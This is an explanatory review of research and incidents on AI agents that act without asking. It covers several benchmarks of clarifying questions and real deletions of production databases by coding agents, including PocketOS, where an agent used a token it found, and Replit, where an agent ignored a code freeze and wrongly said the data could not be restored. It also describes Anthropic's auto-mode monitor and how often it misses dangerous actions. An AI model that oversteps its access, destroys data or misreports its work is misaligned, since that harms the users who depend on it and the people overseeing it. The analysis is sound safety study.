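Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, built puzzles that lack exactly one fact. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left. If she started with x₀ eggs, ate x₁ and has y left, the model knows only that

y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1

The agent can't calculate y, so it has to choose a question from a list. It should ask how many eggs she started with, because the answer would determine y, and not how many she ate, which the puzzle already states. In general, a question is correct if its answer doesn't follow from the facts given and would be enough to determine the target.

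This is about the easiest form the relevance problem can take. The list of possible questions is complete, so the model doesn't have to think of a missing possibility. It also doesn't need to know what anyone would object to.

Li and colleagues tested models on school mathematics problems, written in words and as equations, and on two harder kinds of puzzle. The logic puzzles give rules about a person called Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The model has to find the one further property that would settle whether Alice is, say, pleasant. The planning puzzles describe part of an arrangement of toy blocks, and the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange them. The mathematics problems have 3.5 variables on average, the logic puzzles 38 and the planning puzzles 46. The table shows how often each model chose a correct question.

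| | Equations | Word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98% | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 97% | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 87% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 91% | 30% | 8% |
| Mechanical search, ten steps deep | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 94% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better, but the comparison between asking and solving may hold for longer than the scores. The researchers restored the missing fact, had the models solve the complete puzzles, and then counted only those that a model could solve in at least one complete version. On the planning puzzles, this raised Gemini's rate of correct questions from 47% to just 54%. Gemini often failed to identify the missing fact even when it could find a plan with all the facts supplied. A model can solve a complete puzzle by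 following the facts to the answer, but to choose a question it has to consider what would follow from several possible replies, much as a robot does when it calculates the value of information.

Gemini scored 37% on the logic puzzles both before and after this filtering, which removed none of the 1,150 puzzles from its sample. This result is weaker evidence, because a model could often pass the filter by guessing. The complete puzzles have true-or-false answers, and a puzzle stayed in the sample if the model solved any one of its complete versions.

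In another test, the models could reply "not sure" when a fact was missing. About 42% of the planning puzzles lacked a fact, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to only 0.7% of all the planning puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. Noticing that something was missing was also only weakly correlated with identifying what it was (0.09 to 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). So a robot that has learned to doubt its instructions in general may be no better at identifying the jar.

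### A missing goal stops the work

Agents that do office or programming work don't usually get a list of candidate questions. Huang and colleagues gave agents 48 such tasks, including transcribing audio, setting permissions on a directory and reporting on access logs. Each task came in a complete version and six incomplete ones, each with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They tested two models from DeepSeek's V4 family, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3. Each model attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), for a total of 20,160 runs.

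A run counted as completed if the agent produced the required result by the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the complete instructions, including any missing from the version it received. A run succeeded if it was both completed and compliant. With complete instructions, agents completed 77.0% of runs, complied in 98.7% and succeeded in 76.5%. The results for the incomplete versions follow.

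| What was wrong with the request | Agent asked | Completed | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

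In one task with a missing goal, the request gives a file's location and several things the agent must not do, but doesn't say that the user wants a count of the file's lines. The agent can ask, guess or give up, but it can hardly fail to notice that it hasn't been told what to deliver. Even so, agents asked in fewer than a third of runs with a missing goal. When GLM-5.3 worked in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 such runs ended with the task unfinished and no rule broken. The agent had asked a question in 55 of those 112 runs and stopped without asking in the other 57.

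When the context was ambiguous, agents mostly searched rather than asked. They asked in only 11.7% of runs, and they used about 69% more tokens than when the instructions were complete, presumably because they were comparing possible sources.

When a constraint was missing from the instructions, agents completed the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but every run that completed it broke a rule. GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed secret or internal data in 134 of 141 such runs, compared with one of 141 when it had the full instructions. The kitchen robot is in the same position when it bins the jar.

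### Whether common sense could have supplied the rule

Whether these agents lacked common sense depends on whether common sense would have been enough to guess the rule. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of their 48 sets of constraints a sensible person could have guessed, but the one they describe in detail suggests that the number is small.

In the scheduling task with the forbidden profiles, the agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. Two of the tools it could use are off limits. The complete version forbids access to protected profiles and validation packets, and describes one of the tools as exporting privileged material that "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". The version with the missing constraint drops the prohibition, describes the same tool as a way to "get the complete validation packet for this task", and tells the agent to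 use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

A conscientious human assistant would probably open the packet too. Understanding why people mind leaked passwords doesn't help an agent that doesn't know the packet contains any. A habit of opening only what the task strictly needs would have avoided the problem, but the request encourages the agent to open more. The researchers' instructions for writing all these versions were to remove the warnings, describe the forbidden tools in less detail, and keep the tools available under plausible names. Some names may still have given a hint. One forbidden tool in the directory task has "shadow audit packet" in its name, which might make a careful administrator hesitate.

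The zero in the table also suggests that the agents lacked clues. If understanding had been enough, models with some understanding of privacy and security should have got at least a few of the 2,880 runs right. The result is good evidence that agents rarely ask when nothing prompts them to, but we can learn little from it about how well they understand human concerns.

The runs with an ambiguous constraint are more informative, because the agent has a rule and only needs to work out how far it applies. Across all tasks, an ambiguous constraint raised compliance from 4.7% to 46.6%, but the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose only from 4.9% to 5.8%. Agents took the constraint as a reason to be careful, then nearly always resolved the ambiguity themselves. A kitchen robot like this might spare the jar after hearing "Don't throw out anything important", but it would seldom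 ask whether the jar was important.

### How much the answers would have helped

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Wherever an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task.

This raised estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal was missing, and from zero to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. The 3.2% is the product of two rates (0.049 × 0.648 ≈ 0.032). Agents asked in 4.9% of the runs with a missing constraint, and the same agents succeeded 64.8% of the time on those tasks when they had complete instructions. Answers would have helped a good deal in the few runs where agents asked a question.

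Even 3.2% is a generous estimate, because the method assumes that any question, whatever its topic, recovers all the missing information. It also doesn't count rules the agent broke before asking.

How often an agent asked depended heavily on its harness. Over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The contrast was sharpest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which asked in 25.7% of runs in NullClaw and none in OpenClaw when a constraint was missing. The model had learned the same things about people in both harnesses, so a low rate of questions doesn't show that a model has nothing to ask about.

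It isn't clear which feature of NullClaw made the difference. Agents in NullClaw also asked more often when their instructions were complete, so part of the gap is a general readiness to ask. The other harnesses may also have discouraged questions. Codex, for example, ran in a non-interactive mode, in which an agent has little reason to expect a reply.

### What agents asked about

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, examined the content of the questions agents asked while running errands in a web browser. Content matters because a count of questions doesn't show whether they were the right ones. The 74 tasks involve finding information on live websites or doing things on copies of real ones, such as ordering food or booking a place to stay.

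Each agent received every task once in its original wording and once from each of four simulated users: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical person with a deadline. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played these users. It received the full original instruction and a profile of the person, and wrote the request as that person might, leaving out whatever they wouldn't think to mention. It then answered up to five questions from the agent, which saw only the conversation.

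Across nine models and 3,330 runs, agents scored 69% on average with the original instruction and 44% with the users' own requests. They asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

Some of the 53% were probably good questions. On tasks that involved taking an action, when the user wanted to review things first, agents asked in 78% of runs, mostly to get confirmation. A robot that asks "Shall I take the bin out now?" may be right to check, even though the owner has already mentioned the bin. Still, most questions were about things the request had already pointed to, as the objection to relying on questions predicts.

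On the information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23% of runs) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked questions in more than 5% of runs. When an agent on these tasks asked about a requirement the user had left out, it then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases, whereas agents met the same requirements 61% of the time when the original instruction stated them. On the action tasks, agents met the requirement they had asked about in 14 of 20 cases, but these numbers are small.

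### Making the agent ask

Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask questions did not measurably improve its score on users' requests. Li and colleagues reran the model and required it to ask the user at least one question before acting. It asked an average of 2.4 questions per run, and its score went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a change within the margin of error.

The rule seems to have done harm on action tasks in their original wording, which needed no question. GPT-6 Astra passed 21 of 36 without the rule and 17 of 36 with it. In the five runs that went from pass to fail, the simulated user had replied with a condition that was not in the instruction. For example, the user told the agent to confirm by message before hiring someone, and the agent obeyed and never submitted anything.

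The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the user's profile, with 37 attributes such as age, education, eyesight and spending habits. Scores fell by 2.7 percentage points on information tasks and rose by 2.8 on action tasks, though the rise was within the margin of error. The agent used the profile mainly to adjust the length of its answers, and it gave older users shorter ones. Scores for older users fell by 7 points on information tasks, and these users were no more satisfied.

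A robot can learn from a profile that its owner is 70, careful with money and fond of cooking. Those facts make it a little more likely that the jar holds a sourdough starter, but the robot still has to connect them to this jar. A rule that it must ask something doesn't make that connection either, because the robot could satisfy the rule by asking what time the guests are coming.

Both interventions used a single model, and the profiles described types of people. A record of what one owner had minded in the past might do much better.

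### Hearing a requirement and still missing it

A finding from the same experiment counts against putting too much weight on unasked questions. In 1,230 runs, an agent scored lower on a user's request than the same model had scored on the original instruction. Li and colleagues attributed each of these lower scores to one main cause.

| Main cause of the lower score | Share of the 1,230 runs |
|---|---|
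| The agent took up what the user had said and still got some of it wrong | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements the user never mentioned | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped early because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user had said | 2.1% |

In one run, a user with little time wanted a simple dinner built around a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent offered a choice of pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. It met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it two out of five and complained about the list of choices. The user had already said what they wanted, so the agent's main problem was not a failure to ask.

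On these errands, better questions about what was left unsaid would probably recover only a minority of the losses. However, the 17.1% figure needs adjusting both up and down.

The figure understates how often unstated requirements played a part, because a run that missed both stated and unstated requirements is counted under another cause. On the information tasks, agents missed at least one unstated requirement in 45.7% of the losing runs. A question might also have prevented some of the 59.9%, since "took up" only means that the agent acted on the requirement, perhaps after misunderstanding it. Human annotators often disagreed with the automatic labels for what a user had mentioned and what an agent had taken up, after correcting for chance agreement.

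On the other hand, some unstated requirements were things that no user would mind going without. In a health task, the original instruction named three businesses. The simulated older user asked only for a gym nearby, and the agent found one. This satisfied the request but failed every requirement, because the scoring was still based on the three businesses, which the agent could not have inferred from common sense.

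The kitchen task also differs from these errands in what counts as a loss. The checklist for an information task covers what the user wanted to find out, so it would miss most of the side effects the user would mind, such as the loss of the sourdough starter.

### Learning which questions are worth asking

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to train a model to ask better questions. They used bug reports for real software, where automatic tests show whether an agent has fixed the problem. Two of the researchers first read experts' comments on 112 badly incomplete reports and sorted the missing information into six categories, listed in the table below.

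Next they had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports, leaving out some of these categories each time. On a sample of 700 rewrites, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7%. To estimate how much each missing category contributed to the drop, they used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several contributors by averaging what each adds in different combinations. Information about the error, such as the message or the point where the program crashed, mattered most. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking of the other categories is tentative.

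How often people left out a detail was a poor guide to how much it mattered. Only 3% of the incomplete reports lacked the software version, but the version ranked fairly high in importance. So a model that learned to ask about whatever is usually missing would learn the wrong priorities.

A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run. For example, "Which Python version?" is easier to answer than "What is the optimal version?" Most users could share an error message, but few could describe the order in which the program's internal components run. The kitchen robot's question about "organic matter" is also hard for a user to answer.

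They then trained a small model with 8 billion parameters, called CLARITI, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. The score for a set of questions was the plain average of four parts:

reward = ¼ (not redundant + varied + answerable + relevant)

- The first part is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the report.
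- The second falls when the model repeats itself or uses stock questions that would fit any report.
- The third is the share of questions that the user can answer.
- The fourth is higher for questions about categories that mattered more in the Shapley analysis.

The parts came in this order, and a set of questions that failed one stage earned nothing. Otherwise the model could have easily earned points by asking for information already in the report, which any user can provide.

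Training changed what the model asked about. The table compares it with GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025.

| Category | Weight in the reward | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error itself | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
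| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside documents | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

In one report, a user complains of unexpected spaces in a PDF. Among other things, GPT-5 requested an intermediate file and asked whether the spaces in it were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a typesetting detail that few users would know about. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, a short example, and the version numbers. For another report, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked nothing.

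On 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent fixed 22.4% without any questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. It fixed 41.6% when it had the full reports. CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well, differing by only three reports, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

### Why more questions stopped helping

As the agent asked more questions per report, its success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. A model's later questions are presumably often weaker. Vijayvargiya and colleagues add that useless exchanges do some harm, because the agent has to read them along with everything else.

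Their evidence for this is a version of the model trained without the reward for answerable questions. It asked 2.5 questions per report, and the coding agent then fixed 24.4%, hardly more than with no questions at all. That supports the general idea, but the share of answerable questions was 34% for this version and 37% for the full model, which seems too small a difference to explain a 12-point gap in the fix rate. GPT-5 nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5, also had 34%, yet its questions led to a fix rate of 29.6%. Something else about the questions must have mattered too.

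Even with the full model, about 63% of the questions were redundant or asked for something that the full report didn't contain.

The training shows that an agent can learn where to direct its questions if somebody has measured which gaps cause failures. Like the robot that learns from complaints, the agent learns from failures, but these happened in a test environment and harmed nobody. The method relies on a list of six categories that people drew up after studying the work, and on an automatic test of whether the agent succeeded. To do the same for kitchens, researchers would need a list that includes something like "things people look after" and a reliable way to find out what owners minded losing.

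### The trouble with simulated users

Finding that out from a simulated owner would be risky. In the browser experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The agent passed when given the original instruction, which it followed without asking.

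This weakens the finding that compulsory questions don't help. They may have failed partly because the answers were bad, and a real user would be less likely to give bad answers about their own trip. When real users change their minds or add conditions, the new conditions are what they want, so a checker that holds the agent to the original instruction is wrong.

Invented answers could also make pointless questions look useful. Suppose the kitchen robot asks a simulated owner whether the chipped mug is special. The model playing the owner may well reply that the mug belonged to a grandmother. The robot would then get credit for discovering an attachment that the model made up in response to the question.

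The simulated user in the bug-report study is more tightly constrained. It answers from the full report, so beyond what the agent was given, it knows only what the researchers removed. A real user could run a command and report the result even if the original report didn't include it, so some of the "unanswerable" questions were probably reasonable. Another user might be unable to find information that the report contained. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know less or more than the reports suggest.

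Simulated users are also questionable judges of satisfaction. Two people rated 990 of the browser agents' results on the same five-point scale as the simulated users. Each matched the simulated user's rating exactly about 37% of the time and came within one point about 80% of the time. Simulated users also don't tire of questions, so the researchers can count interruptions but can't measure how repeated questions would wear down a person's patience.

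Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which 451 people took the place of the simulated customers in another benchmark. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. If that holds elsewhere, real requests leave out more than the ones in these experiments, and agents have more to ask about than the results suggest.

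## Incidents and tests with deployed coding agents

Several people have lost data after giving coding agents access to live systems. A coding agent writes software and can execute commands on the machines that run it. Developers usually keep a staging copy of a system, where they try out changes, and a production copy, which customers use. An agent that mistakes production for staging can erase real records during a minor task.

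### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

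To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that grants access, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage. The volume held the production database, and a single command deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

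*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account of the incident. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay for deletions sent by programs.

Nobody had told the agent that the volume served production or that the token was only for web addresses. It could have checked what used the volume and read Railway's documentation. It could also have asked, "The credentials don't match. May I delete this volume to fix that?" Crane would almost certainly have said no, and the agent didn't need to know anything about car rental to ask. Information Age reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied that he "didn't give it access, it found it".

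The agent seems to have missed a feature of the volume, but it also had instructions that, according to Gizmodo, apparently told it never to guess and never to run destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the agent could obey the git rule and still destroy the database. A considerate person would have realized that whoever wrote that rule would mind losing a database even more.

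When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and should have asked first. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns and can be sycophantic, so the agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Abdelwahab does confirm, however, that nobody had told it to delete a database.

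### A rule that Replit's agent ignored

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. According to an article reprinted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts. He told it to freeze the code, and when he came back, the contacts were gone.

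The main cause was the agent's disregard of a stated rule, rather than another unstated feature. A freeze on code doesn't obviously cover data, but Lemkin had also told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025), so the agent didn't have to work out that he would want to be asked. Asking "May I make this change to the database?" would have saved the contacts, and his instructions already required something like it.

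Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". This explanation deserves no more trust than the one in the PocketOS case. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it manually. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from production ones and add a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures protect the data even if the agent ignores its instructions again.

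### Cleaning up duplicates

A case from early 2026 is closer to the sourdough example. Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move a website to Amazon's cloud service, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. He wanted the site to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, a platform that held years of course records. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against this, but Grigorev didn't think separate setups were worth the trouble and cost.

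Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. A job meant to remove duplicates erased the course platform and its database, which Grigorev later got back.

The reports don't mention any instruction to spare the course platform, presumably because it seemed too obvious to state. The agent deleted the platform with Terraform, a program that can create or delete a whole set of servers and databases, and can list beforehand what it would delete. The agent could have asked, "This would also delete the course database. Is that a duplicate?" The cause seems to be a missed feature. But Claude had advised against sharing infrastructure, so it had evidently known at some point that the other site was there, and may have failed to use that fact.

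Another agent deleted 48,000 files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but links to a folder elsewhere. Deleting its contents can therefore unintentionally destroy files in that other folder, much as moving a teacup also moves the spoon in it.

Other requests were ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In both cases, the agent could have listed the matching branches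 or jobs and asked which the user meant.

### Counting every run

Reports like these show that such failures happen, but not how often. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, which lists the case because it caused direct harm. If the agent had stopped and asked, Crane would have had nothing to post about. People also don't report cases where an agent deletes an obsolete test file without asking and is right to do so.

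In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned incidents into a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, in which they could count every run. It has 69 families of maintenance tasks, each drawn from a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. One source is GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017, years before anyone used such agents.

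The researchers wrote each task in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. They varied three things:

- **Intent**, at four levels, is how clearly the request states what to do.
- **Target**, at four levels, ranges from the full name of an object to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several.
- **Breadth of possible damage**, at two levels, is whether the action affects something contained, or something shared or in production where nobody can undo a mistake.

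The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions of a task. Agents worked in isolated containers and didn't need permission for each command. A program then compared the system before and after each run, and recorded a violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

The paper's abstract reports violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but its tables show that these are percentages of only the runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, violations ranged from 27.0% to 46.3%. Codex, for example, acted safely in 15.5% of its runs and committed a violation in 32.6%. It therefore acted in 48.1% of its runs and committed a violation in 67.8% of those.

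| Harness and model | Acted | Violations, of all runs | Violations, of runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

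DeepSeek V4 completed the most tasks safely (36.8%) and also committed the most violations, because it nearly always acted. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option.

Safety fell most when the request left the target unclear. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were safe when the request named the target in full, but only 8.6% were safe when it identified the target most vaguely. The agents usually picked a plausible object and went ahead.

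These percentages don't predict how often accidents happen at work. The researchers made nearly all the prompts vague on purpose, and four of the five setups used small models from 2025. A real operator would also have known more about the company's systems.

### Why danger prompted so few questions

Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it was wide. When they acted, they were about equally likely to act safely in either case. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs.

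Decision theory recommends more caution than that. As with the jar, the worse a mistake would be, the less doubt is needed to justify asking. These agents seem to have responded to how unclear the request was and given little weight to how bad a wrong guess would be.

Ji and colleagues' explanation is that knowing an action is dangerous doesn't tell the agent which fact is missing. If a request mentions "the old branch" and there are three, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. If a request mentions that the branch is in production, the agent knows more than before but has no obvious missing detail to ask about. Agents may also have nothing definite to ask about when the user's intent is very vague. Claude Code asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness but only 49.6% at the fourth.

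There are reasons to be cautious about this result. An agent should often go ahead, even in production, if the request names the exact action and target. The vaguer levels of intent also contained production-like cues, so some of the supposedly contained tasks may already have sounded dangerous. Claude Code asked in 42.0% of the contained runs and 47.1% of the others. Ji and colleagues call this rate flat, but the difference may be a small real increase.

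Agents can also keep acting when they are given no goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models situations from partway through text simulations of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household tasks, 36.7% in the science experiments and 94.6% in online shopping.

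Whether the model acted depended heavily on whether the situation suggested a next step. In the household setting, it acted in 99.7% of responses when there was an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a cupboard, and in 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. An agent doesn't need to understand human concerns to see that "xxxx" isn't an instruction. Guessing is more forgivable in a simulation, where a wrong move does no harm, but the same habit would be dangerous on a live server where a failed login suggests an obvious fix.

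Liu and colleagues think training may encourage this, because a model learning to reproduce recorded actions can often predict the next action from the situation alone. When they trained seven smaller models on such recordings, the models' attention to the words of the task generally declined.

### How often agents ask at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it.

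The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of them were presumably answering questions the agent should have asked.

People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong over approving everything beforehand. This works for mistakes that develop slowly, but Crane would have had only nine seconds to step in.

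Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Its researchers relied on Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, since privacy rules kept them from inspecting the sessions. These figures show that agents ask more when the work is harder, but we can't tell from them whether agents ask too much or too little. Nobody seems to count how often an agent was right to ask, or right to go ahead without asking.

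### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Anthropic says that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue".

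Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

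The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached fifty requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests. Still, the result is strong evidence that permission requests are a poor safeguard when most of them don't matter.

It also changes the calculation about the jar, which assumed that the owner would answer correctly. Suppose the owner is tired of questions about mugs and notices a sourdough starter only 13.6% of the time, otherwise telling the robot to throw it away. With a 10% chance of a starter, asking scores

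0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 50 − 0.5 ≈ −3.9

That is hardly better than binning the jar without asking (−4.1) and much worse than leaving it alone (0). So asking about everything not only takes up the owner's time but also makes the answer to the one important question less reliable.

However, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command or make a single change. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also lets them consider the job as a whole.

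### Letting another model choose the interruptions

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a separate model to decide which actions to block. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions, and users with different habits may have chosen different modes.

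An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The system let 17% of them through and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, the model took "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. A model can recognize a force-push from the command alone, but it has to understand what the user meant and what they would mind losing to judge whether "clean up" permits one.
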